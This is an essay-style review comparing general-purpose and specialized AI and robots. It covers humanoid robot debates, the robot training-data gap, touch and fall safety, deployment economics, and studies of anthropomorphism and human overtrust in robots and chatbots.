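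The paper's main historical example of the *goal lottery*, in which luck or incentives determine the goal, is the history of neural networks. Most researchers neglected them for decades, while companies invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs built from specialists' rules. Neural networks recovered partly because chips suited to them happened to become available. But expert systems were the practical choice at the time, aimed at applications, while neural networks were the unfashionable general method. So although the example is a good argument for supporting several approaches, it is a poor one for putting applications first.

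*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a further reason why incentives might favour AGI in particular. Nobody can check a promise about a vague and distant future, so investors can go on believing it after repeated disappointments, whereas a narrower product, such as a new kind of insulin, can visibly fail. This argument is less convincing now that customers can judge for themselves whether general models are worth paying for.

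*Generality debt* is the most serious of the six for anyone who wants useful systems. It means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that someone will have to make later. An engineer can test a bridge because its specification gives the heaviest load it must carry. If a company advertises a system as able to do anything, nobody can say what its normal operating conditions are, so nobody can test it fully. Postponing such decisions is sometimes wise, since the makers of the first electric motors couldn't have listed every use for them. But a hospital that adopts a general model must decide what the model is for, test it for that purpose and work out who is responsible for its mistakes. That work belongs in *a*, but estimates of the cost of adapting a general model often omit it.

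The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is leaving affected people and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. The paper's example is image-recognition software from Google, Apple and Meta that mistook Black people for gorillas, a problem that, according to the paper, persisted more than eight years after users first reported it. But labelling photographs is a narrow application, so the example shows that specialized systems can exclude people too. The paper's stronger point is that the cost of leading models also limits who decides what they are for. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had already warned in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that trying to outperform people with large autonomous systems tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

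General models do benefit ordinary users. Hassabis points out that almost anyone can use the leading laboratories' technology after a delay of a few months, and people who can't program can now have software written for them. A village clinic might get a tool that no specialist company would have bothered to make, though the clinic would still have no say in what the next model will be good at.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition of AGI might avoid these traps. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, with computing power spread more evenly among them. If the field insists on a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That aim is worthy but at least as vague as AGI, and companies building general models already claim to be pursuing it.

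## Whether robots should have human bodies

A company can copy a general language model for a new customer at almost no cost, but it has to build, power and repair every robot it sells. That makes generality more expensive in a machine's body than in its software. Investors are paying for it anyway, mostly in the form of humanoids. More than 100 companies now make them, says Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*

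Supporters of humanoids make four main arguments: the human shape suits places built for people, one machine could do many jobs, mass production would make it cheap, and it could learn from recordings of people at work. All four have some merit, but they make a much stronger case for arms and hands than for legs.

### Four arguments for the human shape

People made stairs, door handles, shelves and screwdrivers to suit their own bodies. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, says in the federation's *Humanoid Robots* that our environment is "optimized for the human body". A robot of the same shape could in principle start work in a factory or kitchen without anyone rebuilding the room. Joydeep Biswas, the roboticist who helps plan RoboCup, points out in the AIhub discussion that this argument assumes the humanoid works. He says wheels also simplify planning.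 A wheeled base stays put when the robot's arm reaches out, so software planning a simple job, such as moving a block, only has to work out positions. A humanoid may topple as it reaches, so its software must also plan forces, velocities and accelerations.

Legs are better than wheels on stairs and rubble, but many workplaces have neither. Even the robot that won the DARPA Robotics Challenge could kneel and roll on wheels. A building that suits a wheelchair user also suits a wheeled robot. Epoch AI, a research group that has reviewed what robots can do task by task, notes that autonomous wheelchairs already use lifts to carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport.

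The second argument is about the range of tasks a robot can do. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBots that entered the Fukushima plant, is one of the best-known critics of today's humanoids. His *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes the head of the humanoid maker Figure as offering a choice between "millions of different types of robots" and one humanoid that does millions of tasks. A third option is a robot with two arms on a wheeled base, which can do most of what a humanoid can do on a flat floor. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests in the AIhub discussion that several differently shaped robots working together could match a person's range.

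Mass production has already made some humanoids cheap. The *2026 AI Index report* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists the Chinese company Unitree's R1 from $4,900 and its G1 from $13,500. The Norwegian company 1X asks about $20,000 for NEO, a household robot, while Epoch AI puts Figure's robots at $130,000. Even a cheap robot can cost more than a human worker if it works slowly or needs constant help. Factories also make other kinds of robot in large numbers. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to federation figures in HCAMag's *How close are robots to replacing human workers?*. By comparison, AgiBot, one of the larger Chinese humanoid makers, had made about 10,000 units by the time of the Stanford report.

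Figure makes the fourth argument itself. It expects its humanoids to learn directly from videos of people doing chores, because they see from roughly a person's height and have joints in roughly the same places. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. But a robot doesn't need a whole human body to learn from people. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, a research project that *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits with starting much of the current work, people do tasks with specially designed hand-held tools. A robot can then use the recordings directly, as long as its hand, or whatever it has instead of one, matches the tool.

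Brooks predicts that within about 15 years, people will use the word "humanoid" for whatever robots turn out to work, including those with wheels, three arms or suction cups. If he is right, both sides of the debate may claim to have won.

### The IROS debates

In 2026, IROS, one of the largest robotics conferences, held a debate on whether robots should be generalists or specialists. Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University moderated it. They defined a generalist robot as one that can do everything a person can do, and a specialist as one that does specific tasks quickly and reliably. Generalists don't exist yet, while specialists already work in factories and warehouses. Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists. Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda, Yu Sun and Matthew Mason argued for specialists. Mason had three minutes to make his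 case, and published what he said in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (Mason, 2026).

Mason imagines a universe of every task that anyone might ask a robot to do, in which each robot covers a region. A welding robot covers a small region, and a humanoid as capable as a person would cover a large one. Animals also cover regions. An octopus's region overlaps with a person's, but neither contains the other, because each can do things the other can't. Wanting every robot to be a generalist means wanting to delete all the small regions, which Mason compares to wanting every animal to be human. He concludes that the right mix of generalists and specialists depends on the application. In a kitchen, the cook is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are specialists.

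Mason compares the history of robotics to that of astronomy. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and later astronomers found that the Sun wasn't at the centre either. Robots began in science fiction as humanoids, and from the 1960s engineers learned that they could take other forms. Mason thinks that going back to building only humanoids would be a return to vanity.

The picture of regions is useful because it shows that a specialist can do things no person can. Hydrus, a small underwater robot in Epoch AI's review, films pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, a job for which a humanoid body would be poorly suited. The comparison with animals is weaker because a robot company has to pay engineers to design each new model, while species evolve without that expense. Spreading the design cost over many jobs is the main economic reason to build a generalist. Mason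 also argues against the view that *all* robots should be generalists, which the head of Figure comes close to endorsing. But someone could reject that view and still think that generalists should get most of the research money.

The best experimental support for generalists concerns how robots learn. The Toyota Research Institute adapted a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to particular jobs and compared it with models trained on only one job each. The tests included 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. According to Epoch AI, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Physical Intelligence trained a similar model on data from around 104 homes and reports that its robots can tidy homes that were not in the training data. The developer Generalist says its models improve predictably with more data, as language models have, but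 according to The Robot Report, it also admits that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

General-purpose robot software does not require a human body. The Toyota experiment compared training methods, and Physical Intelligence's robots are mostly arms. Stanford HAI describes models that control several different kinds of robot without retraining for each task. A developer could therefore build one general model and sell it in specialized machines, such as a forklift and a towel-folding machine.

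A year earlier, IROS had debated a bolder claim, "Humanoids Will Soon Replace Most Human Workers", with speakers including Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing (AIhub, *What's coming up at IROS2025*, 2025). Nautilus reports that about 80% of an audience of some 3,000 voted no before the debate and 90% afterwards. Goldberg attributes the change mainly to a speaker's argument about the history of unemployment. The second vote is therefore poor evidence of what the audience thought about human-like bodies, but the first suggests that most people who work with robots didn't expect humanoids to replace most workers soon.

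### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. A robot model needs video of a task matched with the exact motor commands that performed it, and nobody had a reason to record those commands. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) uses an estimate by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence to compare the amounts of training data. By that estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the words and images used to train a leading vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at that time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset of the same size would take about 100,000 years.

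More robots would shorten the wait. If *N* robots each spend a fraction *u* of their time recording useful data, they need

*100,000 / (N × u)* years

to fill the gap. With 10,000 robots that never stop, the answer is ten years. AgiBot runs about 100 remotely controlled humanoids for up to 17 hours a day, which yields at most 71 years of data per year, so it would need about 1,400 years. With 10,000 robots on the same schedule, the wait would be about 14 years. The data company Scale AI said it had collected more than 100,000 hours in under a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is a little over 11 years' worth.

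The estimate describes how much more data language models had, but nobody knows whether robots need as much. People become good with their hands in less than 20 years, although evolution has prepared their bodies and brains for it. Developers also usually start from a model that has already learned from text and images, so the robot data only has to add movement. Physical Intelligence says it used under nine hours of task-specific recordings for most of a set of difficult challenges. But its robots averaged only about 52% success on them, so a few hours may be enough for a demonstration and far too little for a product.

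Researchers also hope to get data without having people steer robots. Simulation is the cheapest way, and it works well for teaching robots to move around. Biswas says most modern humanoids learned to walk in simulation, which explains why they can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person. Simulation works badly for hands, because whether a gripper keeps hold of a glass depends on friction, tiny changes in shape and exactly where the surfaces touch. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether the glass falls, and a simulation can look perfect and still get these details wrong. Developers are also trying world models, which learn to generate realistic video of what would happen next, but the video can contain the same errors.

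YouTube has about 35,000 years of video. Much of it doesn't show people doing useful work, and even if all of it did, it would fill only about a third of the gap. A flat image also doesn't record how hard a person is gripping or exactly how the fingers move in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision researchers to find a way to recover those finger movements from video in the foreseeable future.

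He prefers to collect data from robots that are already earning money. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. To make such machines reliable enough to sell, he combines learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as calculating which joint angles will put a gripper in a given place. Customers pay for the first useful skill, and recordings of robots using it help teach a related one. Data from package sorting, for example, helped teach stacking.

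The difficulty is getting varied data. If every industrial robot installed in 2024 recorded its work for a year, the result would be 542,000 years of data, more than five times the gap. But most of the recordings would show the same welding and painting tasks, and a system could learn a lot from them about working on car doors but nothing about doing laundry. Goldberg's plan therefore depends on how well skills transfer to related tasks, and sorting packages is closer to stacking them than to bathing a patient.

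Goldberg still expects general-purpose robots to arrive, and he disagrees with the humanoid companies mostly about when. He accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and sees specialist robots as the way the field can pay for generalists.

### Data or models

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at ICRA on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of it as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argues that the equations of physics work well in controlled settings but fail in ordinary ones, because no engineer can write down everything that might happen in a kitchen. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes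 in ways that engineers previously had to program.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit, so a method that succeeded with text may produce brittle robots. Animesh Garg preferred combining such models with learning from data, because he had seen robots trained only on raw data struggle with rare situations that a physics-based model could anticipate.

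If robots must learn nearly everything from examples, a human shape is attractive because people can supply the examples. An engineer who can calculate how an arm should move has less reason to copy a person, because the calculation can be done for an arm of any shape.

By June 2026 Goldberg was interested in a third approach. His abstract in ICRA's *2026 Plenary Sessions* (2026) proposes having language models write a control program that combines engineered and learned skills. Engineers could read the program and fix one part without retraining the rest. The approach would also let robots benefit from the enormous amount of text and code that language models have learned from, which might make the data gap smaller than it looks.

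### Touch and dexterity

Brooks doubts that the humanoid companies are collecting the right data. They hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all learned from huge collections of examples. But in his 2025 essay, he argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. For speech systems, they cut the raw sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate each slice into frequency bands, using techniques that came partly from decades of work on sending voices down telephone wires. Many image systems use a network structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

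Nobody has a good way to record a touch, store it and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a learning system needs. Yet people rely heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots trained only on video won't become dexterous, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

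Brooks's account of language models is the weakest part of his argument. Engineers do break text into short pieces before training, but as Brooks himself explains, a program chooses those pieces largely automatically. One reader replied with the point that had surprised Hassabis, that these models learned language without acting in the world. The reader suggested that robots might similarly learn to use their hands from video, but acknowledged that nobody has as much data on dexterity as the internet provides for language.

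The match experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers before losing it, whereas a robot would learn without it from the start. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered that she does not do factory work, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and pull out the right object by feel. That is a good answer to companies promising to replace every manual worker, but a robot that can't do this might still be worth buying.

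Robots have since made some progress on tasks that Brooks considered telling. He cited 15 challenges for humanoids set by his colleague Benjie Holson, which any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Physical Intelligence got a robot to put a key in a lock and turn it, as part of the set of challenges on which its robots averaged 52%. Holson called this "a crazy hard precision skill", especially without force sensing. The robot was about five times slower than a person, and the company didn't show it opening any other lock. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. If CATL's figures are right and the robots pay for themselves, Brooks's ten-year forecast is already wrong for one narrow job.

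Other researchers are trying to supply the sense of touch that Brooks says is missing. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group attached a robot hand to a glove. The hand sits about ten centimetres from the wearer's fingers and copies their movements, and the wearer feels some of the force on its joints. Rus's team uses sensors to record volunteers' fingertip pressure, muscle movements and gaze while they cook. The German company Neura Robotics gives its humanoid artificial skin. Brooks does not object to such work. He disputes the claim that ordinary cameras are enough, and developers who add touch sensors are in effect conceding that they are not.

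### What happens when a humanoid falls

Brooks also objects to humanoids on safety grounds. When people walk, their springy tendons store energy at each step and return it at the next. Most current humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful motors to make quick corrections that keep them upright. If a correction works, the legs push the extra energy into the floor, but if it fails, the metal limbs swing freely and hit whatever is nearby.

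Small humanoids seem harmless, but the danger grows quickly with size. If an engineer doubles every length, the volume and therefore the mass increase by 2³, or eight times. A limb moving at the same speed then carries eight times the energy, which is the figure Brooks gives. A fall is worse, because the body is not only eight times heavier but also starts from twice the height. The energy released is

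*E = mgh*

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is how far the centre of mass drops. As an illustration, take a 10-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.45 metres. It releases about 44 joules. Its double weighs 80 kilograms, drops 0.9 metres and releases about 706 joules, which is 16 times as much. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

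A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone, while a wheeled robot usually stops. This makes ordinary safety rules hard for humanoids to meet, because operators normally make a machine safe by switching it off. The risk of falling is a particular problem in care work, where a frail person may need to lean on the robot.

A reply under Brooks's essay, apparently from someone at the maker of the humanoid Digit, disputes some of this. Early versions of the robot had fibreglass springs, and the current one imitates springiness with its motors. The writer says factories already accept robots that work in an enclosed area away from people, so humanoids are nothing special for now. The writer also calls a plan to let Digit leave its enclosure within 24 months conservative. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative "until they are not". Two years from that exchange would be late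 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

Enclosures solve the safety problem but undermine the first argument for humanoids, that they can work in existing buildings without alterations. A factory that has to fence off an area for the robot is already changing its layout, and it could put a simpler machine behind the same fence.

### What robots could do by late 2026

Epoch AI's review looks at the best robot for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. It assesses each robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. The review dates from when Gemini 3 Pro was a leading model, so robots may have improved at some of the tasks since.

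| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Cook simple meals; assemble flat-pack furniture |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connect cables inside a computer; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Works in the laboratory | Sort packages on a conveyor; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
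| Regular commercial use | Pick and place varied items; navigate under water |

The machines in the last two rows are wheelchairs, wheeled carts, four-legged robots, drones, warehouse arms and small submarines, none of which is humanoid. Robots are further ahead in moving around than in handling objects because movement allows larger errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

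Humanoids do better in the middle of the table. In an unedited one-hour video, a robot made by Figure sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. Speed may not matter much, since a robot working 20 hours a day at that rate does five hours of human work. Reliability matters more, because 95% accuracy leaves 50 of every 1,000 packages for somebody to put right. Roboticists told Epoch AI that specialist warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%, which would leave between one and ten.

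DYNA Robotics offers a third possibility, a robot that uses a broadly trained model to do one dull job. In a 24-hour test, the robot folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months. Towels are easier to fold than a family's laundry because they are all the same shape.

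An often-quoted statistic is that household robots succeed only 12% of the time. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes the figure as success on "real household tasks like folding clothing or washing dishes". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* gives the exact score, 12.4%, and traces it to a test called BEHAVIOR-1K. But that test runs in a simulator and uses a wheeled robot with two arms and two-fingered grippers, so the score isn't evidence about walking humanoids, or direct evidence about real homes. It does show how hard long chores are, because the robot gets credit for full success only if it completes every part of the job. On RLBench, another simulated test, the best method averaged 89.4%.

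The 12% figure is also out of date. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, who won the 2025 contest, report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) that the 2026 edition doubled the number of chores to 100 and gave robots less time for each. Their new entry completed 27.3% and came ninth. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% on the 50 chores from 2025. That team tested its own system on the public version of the chores, while the 12.4% came from a hidden set, so the rise is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. Success varies widely between chores. In three rounds of tests reported by *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the second-placed entry made microwave popcorn at least 90% of the time but never made a pizza.

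Larchenko and colleagues let a language model, GPT-6 Astra, act as a coding agent and control the simulated robot on 14 chores that their own trained system did badly. Astra could practise beforehand, and it used software tools to look around and move. On average it met 64% of each chore's goals, against 11% for the system trained on about 1,950 hours of demonstrations. The comparison favours Astra because the team picked those 14 chores after it had done better on them in trials. Even so, the result supports Goldberg's idea that a model's general knowledge can replace some robot data, at least in a simulator, where friction is predictable.

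Outside the laboratory, humanoids remain rare. In one deployment with published results, a Figure robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina loaded more than 90,000 parts for over 30,000 vehicles in 11 months. It ran for about 1,250 hours, an average of less than four hours a day, and handled roughly 72 parts an hour. Stanford HAI found that most companies offer delivery dates and intended uses instead of verified results. Allwork.Space reports that robots in China have started to replace people in a few settings, such as hotel food deliveries and some assembly lines, but are not widely used beyond limited pilots. Goldberg is harsher in Nautilus, saying that companies are building humanoids but not using them for useful work. That is a little too strong if CATL's robots perform as the company says, but it fits most of the other companies.

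### How much work there is, and how varied

The break-even formula for general AI systems depends on how many kinds of task there are. With robots, the amount of work in each task matters just as much, because a machine can only be in one place at a time. Suppose a specialist robot costs *F* a year for one job and is fast enough to do all of it. A general robot costs *c* for each item it handles, plus *m* a year to adapt it to the job. The specialist is cheaper when the number of items a year, *V*, satisfies

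*V > (F − m) / c*

In an invented example, a specialist costs $100,000 a year. A general robot costs $20,000 a year and handles 60 items an hour for 6,000 hours, or 360,000 items, so its cost per item, *c*, is about 5.6 cents. If adapting the robot costs nothing, the specialist becomes cheaper above 1.8 million items a year. If adapting it costs $40,000 a year, the threshold falls to about 1.1 million. If the robot also fails on 5% of items and each failure costs a dollar to fix, *c* almost doubles and the threshold falls to about 570,000. If mass production halves the robot's yearly cost and adapting it costs nothing, the threshold rises from 1.8 million to 3.6 million.

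Two hypothetical factories can buy the same general robot for $20,000, with no adaptation costs. The first makes 3.6 million identical items a year, and needs either one specialist machine for $100,000 or ten general robots for $200,000. The second makes ten products, 36,000 of each a year, and needs either ten specialist machines for $1 million, all idle most of the time, or one general robot. Few real factories are this simple, but the example shows why a car maker and a small workshop can reasonably want different machines.

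Large manufacturers have already organized their work around specialized machines. According to one view reported by Epoch AI, this leaves little for a dexterous robot to do, because the machines handle the repetitive steps and people handle the thinking. The counterargument is that general-purpose robots would let smaller firms automate even if they can't justify a custom assembly line. In warehouses, some specialized robots sell despite costing far more than humanoids. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and appears to work faster than a person.

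Homes have the least work but the most variety, so they ought to be the best market for a general robot. Epoch AI estimates that many households would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Speed hardly matters if the owner is out. But the variety also makes homes difficult, because a robot must handle more new objects and situations there than anywhere else, and its owner will not want to retrain it after buying a different duvet.

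Households have also been buying specialized machines for decades. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market, and mass production has made dishwashers so cheap that nobody needs a robot to scrub plates. People still do the work between the machines, such as carrying plates to the dishwasher. A Figure robot can already load plates, bowls and glasses, add detergent and start the wash, but it does not yet load forks.

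## How human-like machines affect their users

A household robot with a face and two hands may be no better at loading forks into a dishwasher than a plainer machine, but its owner will probably expect more of it. People judge each other by quick signs. Someone who looks up is usually paying attention, and someone who speaks fluently can usually also see what is on the table and remember what happened yesterday. When a machine gives the same signs, users tend to draw the same conclusions about its abilities, feelings and intentions, which is an example of *anthropomorphism*, or attributing human traits to something that isn't human. They may then trust the machine, confide in it or do what it tells them.

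The inference fails because a machine can have one human ability without the others that accompany it in people. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, treats a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do and how smart it is. Nobody expects a Roomba, a flat disc with a handle, to climb stairs or clean windows. People expect a PackBot to cross rubble because it has tracks, and it can. A head and hands lead people to expect that a robot can do nearly everything a person can, which no robot can yet do. Brooks adds that an impressive body may attract investors, who are betting on what the robot will do later, but then disappoint customers, who need it to work now.

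People find chatbots humanlike even though they have almost no appearance. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk for about four minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, after telling them what it was. About 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike, 90% intelligent and 75% conscious. But when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, hardly anyone mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it answered (23%). Many had perhaps not thought about consciousness until they were asked about it, so the 75% may mean less than it seems to.

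In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the team varied the chatbot's design. For some participants, the chatbot had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and uneven response times, while for others it had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Separately, the team made the chatbot either warm and inquisitive or strictly factual. On a five-point scale, the human-like presentation raised the humanlike rating by 0.20, the warm and inquisitive manner by 0.18, and both together by 0.39. None of these changes significantly affected how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

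Earlier robot research, cited in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), found that politeness, speech and human-like faces tend to increase trust. But when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with questions and a game played for rewards, they found that a design that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. The conversations in their study were short and avoided sensitive subjects, so the effects might be stronger when people have more at stake. Still, a human-like manner leads to trust less reliably than its promoters and critics tend to assume.

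### The emergency guide robot

In the best-known experiment on misplaced trust in robots, Paul Robinette and four colleagues at Georgia Tech staged a fire. They described the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, and didn't tell them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a robot to a conference room, closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article.

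A hidden researcher steered the robot. It took some volunteers straight to the room. It led others into the wrong room first and circled twice. For several, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers were reading, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

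*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) reports that all 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller trials with different failures. Across all the trials, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, and all 13 who hadn't seen it fail followed it. In one variation, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

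The team had expected the opposite, because in its online simulations a single failure had roughly halved people's willingness to follow the robot in an emergency. Wagner et al. consider several explanations other than forgetfulness, since most volunteers had recognized the robot's earlier mistake. Some volunteers saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in danger, and some assumed it was part of the experiment. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger itself may increase trust, partly because following a robot lets people hand over responsibility for the decision.

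Following the robot was sometimes reasonable, since in the main experiment it pointed to a real exit and a visitor might assume that a building's own guide robot knew where the fire was. Following its directions toward the dark room is harder to justify. The tendency to follow a guide robot also seems to be robust. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, a 2023 study with 112 people, 95% of participants followed one to a distant and less familiar exit.

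The robot in the fire experiment hardly resembled a person, though writers often cite the experiment as a warning against human-like robots. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) identifies it as a customized Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research machine. It had arms for pointing and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Wagner's *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says the effect of a robot's human-likeness on evacuees is still speculative. The experiment is good evidence that people defer to robots too readily, but it doesn't show that they would have defer​red more to a robot with a face.

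Wagner et al. also describe a robot that waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

To find out whether a human-like manner causes attachment, researchers have to change the manner and keep everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this by altering a language model's internal activity. In simplified form, they replaced the activity *h* with

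*h + λv*

where *v* is a pattern of activity that makes the model more relationship-seeking, and λ is the dose. With λ above zero, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and took an interest in the user. With λ below zero, it was cold and formal. The researchers used five doses from −1 to +1 and checked that the model's replies stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The 0.2-point difference in helpfulness was indistinguishable from zero. The novelty faded over time, and the gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

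People who talked to the friendly versions became more attached to the chatbot. They felt more understood, by 10.3 points, and sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things. Over the month, they grew sadder at parting but felt less understood. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* to continue it, and Kirk and colleagues argue that the two had started to diverge, as they can with gambling. Four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological and social health.

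The comparison with gambling calls for caution because the effects are modest and self-reported. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad when any pleasant routine ends. Sadness did grow faster with the friendlier versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

For a designer, the more important result is that friendliness made people want to come back without making the chatbot any better at helping them. A company therefore has a reason to add friendliness if it measures return visits, but not if it measures how much the chatbot helps. Companies that choose between models by asking users for first impressions will also overestimate how engaging users find a friendly model a month later. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking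 behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. They estimate that the median model of 2025 behaved like their own at λ = 0.28, which is slightly friendly.

Liking and attachment both peaked with moderately friendly versions of the chatbot and were lower with the most effusive one. A company that only makes its chatbot less effusive could therefore increase users' attachment to it.

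### What social cues are good for

Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, one of the first researchers in human-robot interaction, argues that social cues make robots easier to use. People learn in infancy to follow a gaze and read a frown, so a robot that uses the same signals needs less explanation. Kismet, the robot head she built for her doctoral thesis, couldn't see people properly when they stood too close. When someone leaned in, it drew back, and people usually responded by stepping away to where its cameras worked best. In a later experiment, Breazeal's team asked people to teach a robot called Leonardo to press buttons. People taught it more efficiently and handled misunderstandings better when its glances and shrugs showed what it had and hadn't understood.

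Some human-like cues give users true information about a machine. When the robot Kismet drew back, it meant that the person was too close, whatever feelings people read into it. Brooks used the same idea in Baxter, a factory robot whose on-screen eyes looked towards the place where an arm was about to move, so that nearby workers could anticipate it. A chatbot that claims to have missed its user also borrows from human behaviour, but it gives false information. Shneiderman wants machines that users can understand and predict, and a well-timed glance can serve that purpose better than a warning light.

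An opinion piece in MIT Technology Review's *Friendly Machines* (2013) develops this position by distinguishing human-friendly robots from human-like ones. A robot could, for example, behave like a service dog, since many people can communicate with dogs without language. The piece warns, as Brooks does, that a robot that looks too human will raise expectations it can't meet. It also says that robots designed without regard for the people around them have ended up in closets or "mysteriously" disabled and shoved under desks.

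### Androids and robot infants

Some researchers need their robots to closely resemble people because the resemblance is what they are studying. Minoru Asada of Osaka University helped found *cognitive developmental robotics*, which tests theories of child development by building robots that learn as children might. He worked with Yukie Nagai and Koh Hosoda on how babies learn to look where an adult is looking. Their robot looked around for interesting objects while a caregiver looked at one of them. Nobody told it when it had found the right object. Over many attempts, it learned the connection between the direction of the caregiver's face and where it found an object, and began to follow the caregiver's gaze. This showed that a baby could learn the skill without a teacher's corrections, though only studies of babies can establish whether they do learn it that way.

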